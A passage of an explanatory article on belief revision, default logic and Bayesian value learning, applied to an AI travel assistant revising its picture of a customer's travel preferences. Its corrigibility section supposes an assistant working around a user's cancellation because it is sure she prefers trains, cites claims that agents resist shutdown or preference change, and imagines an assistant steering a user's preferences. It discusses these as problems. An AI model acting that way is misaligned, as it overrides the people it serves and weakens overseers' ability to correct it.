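# Belief revision theory as a model for updating an AI system's picture of human values

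## An AI's picture of someone's values, and what revising it involves

Belief revision theory is the branch of logic that studies how a reasoner should change its beliefs when new information arrives, particularly when that information contradicts its existing beliefs. Lin explains in *Belief Revision Theory* that such a theory gives a general account of which ways of revising beliefs are acceptable. The best-known version, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The theory might help an AI system that acts for people, because the system has to form beliefs about what they want, and some of those beliefs will be wrong or go out of date. The theory's main competitor is Bayesian updating, in which the system spreads probability over many hypotheses about what a person wants and shifts it as evidence comes in.

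Suppose a travel assistant has seen a customer, Ana, choose the train over the plane three times and the plane over the bus three times. It concludes that she ranks train first, plane second and bus last. It has never seen her choose between a train and a bus, but it infers from the ranking that she prefers the train. Then Ana says she would rather take a bus than a train.

The preferences for train over plane, plane over bus and bus over train form a cycle, so no ranking can contain all three. The system has to give up at least one, and Ana's remark does not show which. Perhaps she only flew because the buses on those routes ran overnight. Perhaps she has come to like trains less since the last booking, or perhaps she misspoke. Each explanation calls for a different revision.

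### Ana's preferences, the assistant's beliefs and the assistant's aims

Ana's preferences are facts about Ana. The assistant's beliefs about those preferences make up its picture of her values, which may or may not be accurate. The assistant also has its own aim, which is roughly to book whatever trip Ana would want. Any of these can change without the others changing. If Ana stops liking trains and tells nobody, her preferences change but the assistant's picture of them stays the same. If the assistant misreads a booking, it changes its picture even though Ana's preferences are the same as before. The assistant's aim stays the same in both cases.

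Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a formal model around this separation. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but it should not come to want coffee itself. In their model, the robot's objective is always to maximise the human's reward, and only its knowledge of that reward improves. The human and the robot both act, see each other's actions and receive the same reward, which depends on a number θ (theta) that only the human knows.

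One of their examples illustrates the separation with numbers. A human wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ to her and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Fifty of each is worth 50 whatever θ is, while 90 paperclips are worth 90θ. The robot therefore does best to make only paperclips when its average estimate of θ is above 5/9, only staples when the estimate is below 4/9, and the mixture in between. If the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.7, the robot switches from making only staples to making only paperclips, although neither θ nor the objective has changed.

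Logics of preference revision mostly describe how a person's own preferences change, whereas value learning, the research on how AI systems can infer what people want, concerns the AI's picture of those preferences. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, considers a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After sampling menus, she comes to prefer Chinese to Afghan. This creates the same circle as Ana's, so she must adjust her other preferences to stay consistent. Grüne-Yanoff stipulates that no change in the diner's beliefs causes this change in what she wants. An assistant facing the same circle revises only its beliefs about a person's preferences.

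The difference affects what counts as a correct revision. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) states that it aims only to ensure that the choice among possible repairs is coherent, not to prescribe which choice is right. That may well be enough for the diner, since whichever ranking she settles on is then her ranking. But an assistant can settle on a coherent ranking of Ana's preferences and still put her on the wrong vehicle.

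The case for changing as little as possible only partly carries over from a person's own preferences to an assistant's picture of them. Grüne-Yanoff gives several reasons why a person should not alter preferences unnecessarily: revising takes effort, old preferences store the results of reasoning the person may have forgotten, and stable preferences support long-range plans and a sense of who one is. The point about stored reasoning applies fairly well to an assistant, whose old conclusions summarise real observations. The point about identity doesn't apply, because the identity is Ana's, and an assistant that kept its old picture of her values for the sake of her continuity would be overruling her.

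### Statements and probabilities

The picture can be written as a set of preference statements, each ranking one option above another for a person. A preference order is a collection of such rankings that never places an option above itself and is transitive, so if train is above plane and plane is above bus, then train is above bus. In the AGM theory, a reasoner's beliefs form a belief set, which contains everything that follows logically from it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Logic of Belief Revision*, 2006). Many later models start instead from a belief base, the shorter list of sentences that the reasoner holds explicitly. The assistant's base contains two statements about Ana, train over plane and plane over bus, and the assumption that her preferences are transitive. Its belief set also contains train over bus, which follows from them.

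Revision means adding a sentence and giving up whatever must go to keep the whole consistent. In Ana's case it is not enough to delete the conclusion that contradicts her, because train over bus follows from the two statements underneath and would come straight back. At least one of those must go as well. Haret and Wallner open with a case of exactly this form, using numbered items, and with Ana's options put in their place the possible results are these:

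| What the assistant keeps from before | The revised picture |
|---|---|
| train over plane | bus, then train, then plane |
| plane over bus | plane, then bus, then train |
| neither | bus over train, and no view about the plane |

A rule for resolving conflict has to pick one row. Haret and Wallner rank the statements themselves, so that the better-ranked statement survives and a tie removes both. Work on AGM uses a similar ordering, called entrenchment, to determine which beliefs to give up last. An assistant could rank statements by counting observations, but Ana's choices stand at three against three, so both statements would be removed. The assistant would then have no opinion on train against plane, even though it had seen her pick the train every time. Breaking the tie by recency would avoid this, but somebody would have to justify favoring recent choices. This difficulty is general.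 *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that AGM needs such orderings but that AGM offers limited guidance on how to obtain them from users or data.

Applying the formalism also requires choosing what it should revise. *Database Querying under Changing Preferences* notes that belief revision takes a theory and a formula and returns a new theory, while preference revision takes two preference relations and returns a third. An assistant could hold sentences about Ana, with transitivity as one more belief that it might in principle give up, or a copy of her ranking, with transitivity built in. Haret and Wallner, who work with rankings, warn that the transitivity requirement makes it far from straightforward to carry over results from belief revision.

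The other way to write down the picture uses reward functions. A reward function assigns numbers to outcomes or actions to represent what a person wants: train 3, plane 2, bus 1, for instance. The assistant does not commit itself to one such function. It gives each candidate a probability and changes the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D)

R is a reward function and D is what the assistant has observed. P(R) is the probability the assistant gave R before observing D, and P(D | R) is how probable D would be if R were correct. Dividing by P(D), the overall probability of the observations, makes the new probabilities add up to one. The resulting distribution over candidate reward functions is the reward posterior.

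To calculate P(D | R), the assistant needs a theory of how people choose. Machine learning commonly uses Boltzmann rationality, under which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, 2024). The choice is random when β is zero, and the person picks the better option more reliably as β increases, approaching perfect choice. Researchers apply the same formula to stated comparisons. With β at 1 and the numbers just given, the chance that Ana would name the bus over the train is about 12 per cent, so her remark counts against that reward function without ruling it out.

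Ana's remark creates a contradiction to resolve in a set of statements, but is only an unlikely observation under a probability distribution. Neither format can represent circular preferences. Because numbers are ordered, no reward function on three options can put train above plane, plane above bus and bus above train. If Ana does choose that way, perhaps because she compares trains with planes on comfort and buses with trains on price, both formats will misdescribe her until someone adds comfort and price to the description of the options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a deeper objection. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, which a scalar reward leaves out. To that extent, a list of rankings or a distribution over numbers is only a partial picture of someone's values.

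The term "belief revision" can also mislead. The introductory web article *Bayesian update* uses it as another name for a change in probabilities, whereas logicians usually mean an operation on sentences.

### Corrigibility, stability and changed objectives

One test of either method is corrigibility, a system's readiness to accept correction or shutdown. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2014), which announced the paper that introduced the notion, calls a system corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention". It adds that rational agents have incentives by default to resist shutdown or changes to their preferences. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, calls a goal corrigible if it allows changes that people request through designated channels. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that the original notion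 also requires the system not to deceive and to preserve and repair its safety measures.

These definitions concern interventions on the system, including its aims, whereas Ana's remark about buses is so far only evidence about her. Both matter when a correction conflicts with what the assistant already believes. If Ana tells the assistant to cancel a train it has booked, and it is confident that she prefers trains, it might treat the cancellation as her mistake and look for a way around it. A system that follows sound rules for revising its picture could still behave this way, and a system could stop whenever anyone told it to without learning anything about Ana. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) presents corrigibility as an alternative to specifying all of human value, with the system staying open to correction whether or not its picture is right.

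The test of stability is how the AI's picture of a person's values changes over many corrections. One offhand remark should not outweigh six consistent choices, but the picture has to change when evidence against it accumulates.

The remaining test, changed objectives, is whether a method can distinguish an old mistake from a new preference. If Ana never liked trains, the assistant's earlier conclusion was wrong and it should reinterpret her past bookings. If she used to like them but has since stopped, the conclusion was right at the time but no longer holds. The founding models on both sides handle this distinction poorly. AGM has no explicit representation of time, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. A function takes a belief set and an input and returns a new belief set. In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, θ is static by definition. *Learning the Preferences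 of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds the same assumption in work that tries to model human error more realistically, which also treats the way a human chooses as fixed.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) criticises alignment research more broadly for typically treating preferences as stable enough to infer and then optimise for. A system aligned to someone's preferences at one moment may misrepresent their longer-term commitments. Worse, measuring only whether expressed preferences are satisfied cannot distinguish a system that respects people from one that shapes what they come to want. If an assistant steered Ana towards buses and then recorded that she likes them, its picture of her would be accurate even though it had helped create that preference.

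### Two histories and their few meeting points

Belief revision grew out of computer science and philosophy at about the same time. Programmers needed to change databases without leaving contradictions in them. In 1979 Jon Doyle published work on truth maintenance systems, programs that record the reasons for each conclusion so that they can withdraw it when the reasons fail. Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi added priorities among database entries in 1983. In philosophy, Isaac Levi posed many of the central problems in the 1970s. Alchourrón and Makinson came to the subject from studying changes in legal codes, and Gärdenfors from the logic of conditional sentences. Their joint 1985 paper gave the field its general framework.

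Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. In 2000, he and Andrew Ng defined it as the task of inferring, from measurements of an actor's behaviour, which reward function the actor is optimising. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and early methods used a rule of thumb to choose one. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir made the problem Bayesian by placing an explicit prior on rewards. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, introduced in 2016, models the observed expert as a partner with a reason to teach.

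Little work connects Bayesian and AGM-style models of preference revision. In 2011 Grüne-Yanoff knew of no earlier comparison between them, and his own comparison concerns people revising their own preferences. The closest formal link is *Preference revision and Bayesian updating* (2026), which develops a theory of minimal change. In this theory, an agent gives up no more than the new information requires, and it trusts some of its preferences more than others. If it places that trust in its earlier conditional preferences and its preferences over acts whose outcome is certain, the theory yields the same result as Bayesian updating. If it places its trust elsewhere, the results can differ. A companion paper, *Bayesian update rules and minimal-change preference revision* (2026), extends the comparison to agents with beliefs that no single probability function can represent. Neither paper's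 result is about an observer's picture of someone else.

Haret and Wallner mention AI alignment as one of several motivations, since an artificial agent cannot learn people's preferences instantly and must presumably acquire them in steps, revising along the way. But their model takes each new preference at face value and ignores where it came from. An assistant interpreting Ana's remark cannot ignore that, because it also has to work out whether she meant what she said. In the value-learning literature, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) acknowledges the objection that an AI system might not use Bayesian updating on the human preferences it receives, or might not change its beliefs at all, and calls this an open issue.

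*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) makes the most direct proposal to bring AGM into the training of AI systems. Gupta and colleagues took about 115,000 pairs of prompts from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. Each pair asked a language model to explain why one side is right and then why the other is, and they scored how well the two answers agreed from 0 to 100. Among the chat models tested, Claude Haiku 3.5 scored highest at about 69, partly because it often refused to answer, and GPT-5's chat version scored about 19. They suggest that a training algorithm compatible with AGM could, in principle, produce consistent beliefs during the first stage of training and so reduce the need for large sets of examples of good behaviour. Disagreement in the training text could supply the entrenchment ordering, with "vaccines are good for society" held firmly and "technology is an inherent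 good" held weakly.

They also say nobody can build it yet because researchers lack operators that detect contradiction or consequence inside a neural network's representations. The scores are evidence of inconsistency, but not evidence that AGM-style training would fix it. The proposal also concerns a model's own stances, so even a working version wouldn't settle how the model should revise its beliefs about Ana.

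## Inferring preferences by default and withdrawing them on new evidence

The travel assistant first inferred two rankings from Ana's bookings, then deduced from them, by transitivity, that she prefers trains to buses. No new fact can undermine that deduction as long as its premises stand. The first step is weaker. If the assistant learned that the planes were full each time Ana took the train, her bookings would no longer support the conclusion that she prefers trains to planes, even though every booking would still be on record.

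Deductive consequence is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Consequence is non-monotonic when adding a premise can invalidate a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the standard example. We infer that Tweety flies because Tweety is a bird and birds usually fly, and we withdraw that conclusion when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Logicians developed their tools for non-monotonic reasoning using cases like this one, as well as legal and medical rules, so applying them to Ana's preferences is an analogy.

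### Building a set of conclusions about Ana

A default is a rule whose conclusion holds unless something counts against it. In the default logic that Ray Reiter published in 1980, a default has three parts: a prerequisite that the reasoner must already accept, a justification that must be consistent with what it accepts, and a conclusion. For one pair of options, "what a person repeatedly chooses, she normally prefers" becomes:

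Ana repeatedly chose train over plane : Ana prefers train to plane / Ana prefers train to plane

This default is "normal" because its justification and conclusion are the same sentence. We call it the train rule, and the matching default for plane and bus the plane rule.

Reiter defined an extension, a stable set of conclusions, by a circular condition. A set E is an extension if applying the defaults to the facts, and checking consistency against E itself, yields exactly E. To use the definition one has to guess E and then test it. Antoniou, in *A Tutorial on Default Logics*, replaces the guess with a procedure that keeps two lists. "In" holds what the reasoner accepts, and "Out" holds sentences that must never turn up in "In". For Ana it runs as follows:

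1. "In" starts with her bookings, the assumption that preferences are transitive and never run both ways, and everything that follows from these. "Out" is empty.
2. The train rule applies, because its prerequisite is in "In" and nothing there contradicts its justification. "In" gains train over plane, and "Out" gains the negation of that sentence.
3. The plane rule applies in the same way. "In" gains plane over bus and, by transitivity, train over bus.
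4. No default remains to apply and no sentence is on both lists, so "In" is an extension.

Applying the plane rule first gives the same result.

### Rebutting and undercutting the inference

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, which is information that removes the support for a default conclusion. One kind, the rebutting defeater, is a reason to believe the opposite. Suppose Ana says that she dislikes trains and would rather fly. Her preference for planes over trains then enters "In" as a fact, the train rule no longer applies, and the assistant reverses its earlier view.

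An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion. Suppose the assistant learns that Ana's employer pays only for train tickets on that route. Her train bookings are then no longer evidence of her own taste, though she may still like trains. In Pollock's example, an object looks red under a red lamp. Learning about the lamp removes the reason for thinking the object is red, but gives no reason for thinking it is some other colour. An assistant that mistook an undercutting defeater for a rebutting one would start booking flights for Ana, who may be happy on the train. The assistant should instead drop its conclusion that she prefers trains and ask her, or look at trips she paid for herself.

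The train rule as written cannot handle this case, because the employer's policy is consistent with Ana preferring trains and so doesn't block the rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* lists the inability to represent undercutting as one of default logic's failings. That is right about normal defaults, but one of Antoniou's examples suggests a way around it. German football organisers assume that a match will take place unless there is snow in the stadium, so "no snow" is the justification and "the match takes place" is the conclusion. Snow blocks this default without establishing that there will be no match. The train rule could likewise include a second justification, that nobody dictated Ana's choice.

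This repair has two drawbacks. Somebody has to foresee the exception and write it into the rule. Also, a theory with only normal defaults always has at least one extension, but a theory with other kinds may have none.

### When the defeater is itself defeated

Suppose the assistant has given the train rule its second justification and infers, also by default, that Ana made her three train bookings because her employer's policy required them. It then learns that the policy took effect only after the last booking. The assistant should now conclude again that she prefers the train, a pattern known as reinstatement.

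Default logic does this without any special rule. While the date is unknown, the policy default puts "the policy dictated the bookings" into "In", which blocks the train rule. Applying the train rule first would put the same sentence into "Out", but the policy default would then add it to "In", and the overlap would disqualify the result. So there is one extension, and it contains no preference for trains. Once the assistant knows the date, the policy default contradicts the facts and cannot apply, so the train rule can.

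Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of argumentation gives the same answer using only the attacks between arguments. The argument from the policy attacks the argument from the bookings, and the argument from the date attacks the argument from the policy. Dung calls a set of arguments admissible if its members do not attack one another and together attack every argument that attacks any of them. The bookings and date arguments together are admissible. The bookings argument alone is not, because it does not attack the policy argument. The policy argument cannot belong to any admissible set, because no argument attacks the date argument.

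The assistant can reinstate the conclusion only because it kept its record of the three bookings when it learned of the policy, instead of deleting it as worthless.

### Conflicting defaults

Once the facts include Ana's remark that she would rather take a bus than a train, the assistant cannot apply both rules. If it applies the train rule first, it gets the ranking bus, train, plane. This contradicts the plane rule's conclusion, so the plane rule cannot apply. If it applies the plane rule first, it gets plane, bus, train, and the train rule cannot apply. There are therefore two extensions, which match the two complete rankings that Haret and Wallner's approach would allow.

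A bold (or "credulous") reasoner treats a conclusion as acceptable if it appears in at least one extension, while a cautious (or "skeptical") reasoner accepts only what appears in all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the bold style with practical decisions, where it helps to see every defensible option before choosing, and the cautious style with updating beliefs. If a route offers only a train and a plane, a bold assistant could defend booking either, while a cautious one would favor neither and would have to ask.

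The cautious assistant can still conclude that the plane is not in the middle of Ana's ranking, because it comes last in one extension and first in the other. Logicians call this a floating conclusion because conflicting arguments lead to it. It would be useful here, since asking Ana "plane or bus?" would then settle her whole ranking. But it depends on at least one of the two rules being right about her. If the planes were full whenever she took the train, and the buses ran overnight whenever she flew, her real ranking could be bus, plane, train. The logician John Horty accepts floating conclusions when the value of drawing conclusions is high relative to the harm of being wrong, and advises against them as that harm increases.

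Treating Ana's remark as a fact was also a choice, since she may have misspoken. The assistant could instead rely on another default, that people normally prefer what they say they prefer. It would then have three defaults, any two of which are consistent but not all three, and so three extensions. In one of them, it keeps its old ranking and disregards what she said. A cautious assistant would then have no view about any pair.

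The specificity principle resolves some conflicts between defaults by letting the more specific rule override the more general one. Suppose Ana normally prefers the train to the plane, but on journeys of more than eight hours she normally prefers the plane, and her next trip takes ten. Every long journey is a journey, so the long-journey rule is more specific and overrides the general one. Reiter's original logic has no such principle and would return two extensions. Horty adds a priority ordering over defaults, which leaves only the extension that uses the long-journey rule. Pollock, by contrast, accepted specificity only for certain statistical generalisations. The principle does not help with Ana's remark about buses, because neither the train rule nor the plane rule is more specific than the other.

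### The Kraus-Lehmann-Magidor conditions

Default logic is one system among many. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics*, looked for general patterns that important families of such systems do or should follow. Write A ⇝ B for "if A, normally B", meaning that someone who knows A is willing to jump to the conclusion B. A "preferential" relation satisfies six conditions:

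| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Reflexivity | A ⇝ A |
| Left logical equivalence | if A and B are logically equivalent and A ⇝ C, then B ⇝ C |
| Right weakening | if A ⇝ B and B logically implies C, then A ⇝ C |
| And | if A ⇝ B and A ⇝ C, then A ⇝ (B and C) |
| Or | if A ⇝ C and B ⇝ C, then (A or B) ⇝ C |
| Cautious monotony | if A ⇝ B and A ⇝ C, then (A and B) ⇝ C |

Cautious monotony requires that a reasoner who learns something it already expected should keep its existing conclusions. Suppose Ana's bookings lead the assistant to infer that she prefers trains and that she will accept the next train it offers. If she accepts, the assistant must still conclude that she prefers trains.

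Reiter's logic, read cautiously, violates this condition. David Makinson's counterexample has two defaults, "normally a" and "given a-or-b, normally not a". With no facts, the only extension contains a, and so also a-or-b. If the reasoner now records a-or-b as a fact, the default for "not a" can apply first. That creates a second extension without a, so a cautious reasoner no longer concludes a. An assistant with a long-term memory could run into this problem by saving its own conclusions as though it had observed them. Antoniou describes Schaub's remedy, which is to save the conclusion as a new default that carries the assumptions behind it.

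Rational monotony is stronger. It requires that if A ⇝ C, and A does not normally imply that B is false, then (A and B) ⇝ C. The reasoner must therefore keep a conclusion when it learns something it had not expected to be false. Lehmann and Magidor argue in *What does a conditional knowledge base entail?* that every reasonable system of default inference satisfies rational monotony.

The conditions correspond to a plausibility order, a ranking of possible situations from most to least normal. A ⇝ B holds when B is true in all the most normal situations in which A is true. For a preferential relation, the order may leave some situations incomparable. Rational monotony requires the order to sort situations into levels.

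Lin recounts Robert Stalnaker's counterexample to rational monotony. Someone believes that Verdi is Italian and that Bizet and Satie are French. When she learns that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, she gives up her beliefs about those two but still thinks Satie is French. Her beliefs now leave open that Verdi and Satie are compatriots. But if she had learned at the same time that Verdi and Satie are compatriots too, she would have had to doubt that Satie is French, because all three might be Italian.

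Undercutting also causes trouble. If the assistant has no opinion about whether an employer restricts Ana's bookings, rational monotony requires it to keep believing that she prefers trains after it learns of the restriction. The assistant can avoid this by explicitly presuming that she chose freely. The restriction then contradicts that presumption, so rational monotony no longer applies. But designers would have to ensure that the assistant held such a presumption for every way its evidence might mislead it.

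### Default inference as revision

Makinson and Gärdenfors noticed that default inference and belief revision are closely related. Let K be the assistant's present belief set and K * A the result of revising it by A. B follows by default from A, written A ⇝ B, exactly when B is in K * A. What follows by default from "Ana would rather take a bus than a train" is then whatever the assistant would believe after revising K by that sentence.

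Freund and Lehmann (1994) show in *Belief revision and rational inference* that if the revision satisfies the AGM postulates, the resulting relation is rational, meaning it meets all six conditions and rational monotony. It also never derives a contradiction from a consistent premise. Reflexivity, for instance, follows from Success, the postulate that a reasoner always accepts new information. Conversely, every relation with these properties comes from some AGM revision of some belief set.

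The objections therefore carry over to AGM. The problem with undercutting arises there from a condition called Preservation, under which a reasoner keeps all its old beliefs whenever new information is compatible with them. Pollock and Hans Rott respond by starting from default reasoning. Their reasoner keeps a foundation of basic beliefs, adds new information to it and works out afresh what follows by default, so it can lose conclusions without meeting a contradiction. This approach suits an assistant that has a log of bookings, and it is how the conclusion about trains came back once the date of the policy was known.

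The correspondence holds the starting beliefs fixed. Revision takes a belief set and a sentence as inputs, but default inference takes only the sentence, so each belief set K has its own inference relation. The AGM postulates barely constrain how the relations for different belief sets relate to each other, so they give little guidance on a second correction. Freund and Lehmann add a postulate that when new information contradicts the old beliefs, the result depends on the new information alone. Revision operations and rational inference relations then match one to one. But two assistants with different pictures of Ana, both contradicted by her remark, would have to end up with identical beliefs about everything, including her taste in hotels. Freund and Lehmann expect readers to dislike the postulate at first, and they suggest that the AGM framework is the wrong one for studying repeated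 revision.

An AGM belief set also can contain "Ana prefers trains" but not the default rule that produced that belief, and Gärdenfors proved that adding conditional beliefs that mirror the revision operation makes the theory trivial. The revised set therefore does not show which rule failed. Reiter's logic is outside the correspondence because it violates cautious monotony.

### Where the defaults and priorities come from

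Everything the assistant inferred about Ana depended on the rule that repeated choice normally shows preference, and default logic has no method for finding or testing such a rule. Kraus and colleagues take the defaults as given. Wolfgang Spohn objected that Pollock's system is based only on intuitions about how a reasonable person would respond, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy extends the criticism to default logic. Two designers with different intuitions could build assistants that reason equally well but reach different conclusions about Ana.

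Lehmann and Magidor's rational closure partly solves the problem of setting priorities by deriving a ranking from the defaults themselves. *Defeasible Conditionals using Answer Set Programming* (Dennison, Heyninck and Meyer, 2026) gives a way to compute it that is faster than an existing solver. The algorithm treats every default as if it had no exceptions and looks for prerequisites that then lead to a contradiction. A long journey is one such prerequisite, because the default for journeys is a train and the default for long journeys is a plane. The algorithm therefore moves the long-journey rule up a rank. To answer a question about a long journey, it discards the lowest ranks until the contradiction disappears, which leaves the plane as the answer.

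With Ana's remark about buses, the train rule and the plane rule have the same rank, so the same procedure discards both, however many bookings support either one. Haret and Wallner's method treats ties the same way. The procedure can also discard too much. If Ana also normally likes early departures, that default has the bottom rank, so the procedure drops it for long journeys. This is sensible if she likes early trains because they are quiet, but too cautious if she is simply a morning person.

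Horty responds by treating priorities as conclusions of further defaults, such as "recent choices normally outweigh older ones". An assistant could then give up a priority when evidence counted against it, though someone would still have to supply the higher-level rule. Osta-Vélez and Gärdenfors derive an ordering from conceptual spaces, a psychological model of how people organise concepts. This may explain which defaults people find natural, but a default that people find natural can still be false of Ana.

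Probability provides an independent standard: a default is sound if its conclusion is very likely given its prerequisite. Lehmann and Magidor prove that rational relations are exactly those that can be represented by a kind of probability model that allows infinitely small probabilities. In that model, "normally" means with a probability infinitely close to one, and few everyday rules are that reliable. But if the threshold is lowered to "more likely than not", it becomes unsafe to chain defaults. Suppose three quarters of people who repeatedly choose trains prefer them, two thirds of those who prefer them would want a rail pass, and nobody else would. Each step is more likely than not, but only half of the people who repeatedly choose trains would want the pass.

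## Revising the picture when a correction contradicts it

Ana's remark about buses forces the assistant to drop something it believed. Gärdenfors points out in *Belief Revision* (1992) that logic alone does not determine what to drop. AGM gives conditions that every acceptable revision must meet and uses orderings to choose among the revisions that meet them.

### The eight postulates

As before, K is the assistant's belief set and K * A is the result of revising K by A. K + A contains everything that follows from K and A together, even if the two contradict each other. Cn(X) contains everything that follows from X.

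| Postulate | In symbols | What it requires of the picture of Ana's values |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * A = Cn(K * A) | The new picture contains everything that follows from it. |
| Success | A ∈ K * A | After Ana's remark, the picture ranks bus over train. |
| Inclusion | K * A ⊆ K + A | The assistant adds nothing beyond what follows from the old picture and the remark together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬A ∉ K, then K * A = K + A | If the remark is compatible with the old picture, the assistant keeps all of it and adds the remark. |
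| Consistency | K * A is consistent if A is | The new picture contains no contradiction unless the remark itself does. |
| Extensionality | If A and B are logically equivalent, then K * A = K * B | Two ways of wording the same remark have the same effect. |
| Superexpansion | K * (A ∧ B) ⊆ (K * A) + B | What the assistant concludes from two remarks made together follows from revising by one and adding the other. |
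| Subexpansion | If ¬B ∉ K * A, then (K * A) + B ⊆ K * (A ∧ B) | If the second remark fits the picture as revised by the first, then revising by both together keeps everything that revising by one and adding the other would keep. |

Success is the most controversial of these, because Ana may have misspoken. Vacuity includes the Preservation condition that caused trouble with undercutting. Neither Vacuity nor Inclusion restricts the assistant once a remark contradicts its picture, since K + A then contains every sentence.

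That leaves very little to enforce minimal change, although this is Gärdenfors's motive for the postulates. He reasons that information takes effort to acquire, so a reasoner should not discard it needlessly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a revision rule that satisfies the postulates but, whenever a remark contradicts the picture, keeps only the remark and its logical consequences. An assistant that followed this rule would forget which hotels Ana likes after her comment about buses.

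### Plausibility orders and entrenchment

The postulates leave some choices open, and a plausibility order settles them. This is the ranking of situations described earlier for default inference. *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) sets out the standard construction, in which the situations that fit the current beliefs rank highest. After revising by A, the reasoner believes whatever holds in all the highest-ranked situations among those where A is true.

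Ana's three options allow six strict rankings. The assistant's order puts train, plane, bus first. Three of the others place the bus above the train:

- bus, train, plane
- plane, bus, train
- bus, plane, train

The highest-ranked of these becomes the assistant's new picture. If two tie for highest, the new picture includes only what they have in common.

In 1988 Adam Grove proved a representation theorem for revisions produced in this way. Every plausibility order yields a revision that satisfies all eight postulates, and every revision that satisfies them can be produced from some plausibility order. A designer who accepts the postulates has therefore committed the assistant to an order, even if nobody has written it down. The theorem does not determine which order to use. Even the rule that discards the beliefs about Ana's hotels corresponds to an order, with one level for the situations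 that fit the current beliefs and a second for all the others.

Entrenchment gives the same revisions by ordering sentences instead of situations. If A implies B, then B is at least as entrenched as A, because nobody can give up B and keep A. A conjunction is as entrenched as its less entrenched part. Sentences the reasoner does not believe are at the bottom, and only logical truths are at the top. The definitions imply that B belongs to K * A exactly when "if A then B" is more entrenched than "not A". So the assistant keeps "train over plane" after learning that Ana ranks bus over train if it held "if Ana ranks bus over train, she still ranks train over plane" more firmly than "Ana does not rank bus over train". Holding "train over plane" itself more firmly than "Ana does not rank bus over train" is sufficient but not necessary.

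Gärdenfors proposed that beliefs with more explanatory power should be more entrenched, so that a law of nature normally outlasts a report of a single fact. For the assistant, "Ana puts comfort first" might explain a dozen bookings and so should outlast "plane over bus". He ranked beliefs by entrenchment partly because it is hard to define precisely how much information a revision loses. Research on preferences has often measured that loss by counting, since a ranking consists of pairs, which are easy to count.

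### How transitivity ties preferences together

To limit excessive forgetting, Rohit Parikh and others added conditions to AGM that protect beliefs unrelated to the new information. Sentences count as related if they need some of the same basic vocabulary. Ana's remark concerns neither train and plane nor plane and bus. If each ranking of two options is a basic sentence of its own, "train over plane" and "plane over bus" share no vocabulary with the remark, so the added conditions protect both. The assistant would then give up transitivity instead of either older ranking, and the three rankings would form a circle.

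To avoid this, the designer has to build transitivity into the logic, so that the assistant cannot give it up. One remark can then force the assistant to remove several statements. Alechina, Liu and Logan, in *Efficient minimal preference change*, give the example of Alice, who likes apples best and bananas least, with pears and oranges in between. On learning about the health benefits of bananas, she comes to prefer them to apples. Dropping "apples over bananas" isn't enough, because it still follows by way of pears and by way of oranges. She must also drop a statement from each of those routes, which makes three in all. In general, the number of statements to remove is one plus the number of options between the two. If Ana had ranked ten ways of travelling and then put the last above the first, the assistant would have to remove at least nine statements.

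Each route has two links, and breaking either is an equally small change. Alechina and colleagues' algorithm always breaks the link on the same side. In Ana's case, it would drop "plane over bus" and return the ranking bus, train, plane, for a reason unrelated to Ana. The algorithm is fast when there is one statement to remove. Alechina and colleagues prove that finding the smallest removal for several statements at once is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

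Preferences can also change in ways that have no direct counterpart among the AGM operations. In 1995 Sven Ove Hansson distinguished four kinds of change:

- **Revision:** Ana acquires a preference, such as bus over train.
- **Contraction:** she stops preferring the train to the plane, without necessarily coming to prefer the plane.
- **Addition:** a ferry service opens, and she has a new alternative to consider.
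- **Subtraction:** the bus company closes, and an alternative disappears.

Addition requires the assistant to rank the ferry even though none of its beliefs was wrong. Subtraction can destroy information. Suppose the assistant's belief base had contained only "train over bus" and "bus over plane". Deleting every statement about buses would also delete its grounds for ranking trains over planes, so it would have to record "train over plane" first.

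Hansson's rule for revision is to accept the new preference and otherwise stay as similar as possible to the old ones. In Grüne-Yanoff's account, similarity depends on how many pairwise preferences differ, and the modeller can mark some preferences as the last to change. If none are marked, the rankings bus > train > plane and plane > bus > train are equally good for Ana, because each reverses two of her three original pairwise preferences. The rule rejects bus > plane > train because it reverses all three.

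### Haret and Wallner's operator

Haret and Wallner break such ties with a ranking of the comparisons themselves. They work with direct comparisons, which are those between neighbours in the old ranking, and assume that these came from explicit information while the rest came from transitivity. Ana's ranking has two, train over plane and plane over bus. The operator then works as follows:

1. Start with the new statement, bus over train, and add every old comparison that does not form part of a cycle with it. Here there are none. If the old ranking had ended with a ferry, the three comparisons that put the ferry last would go in at this point.
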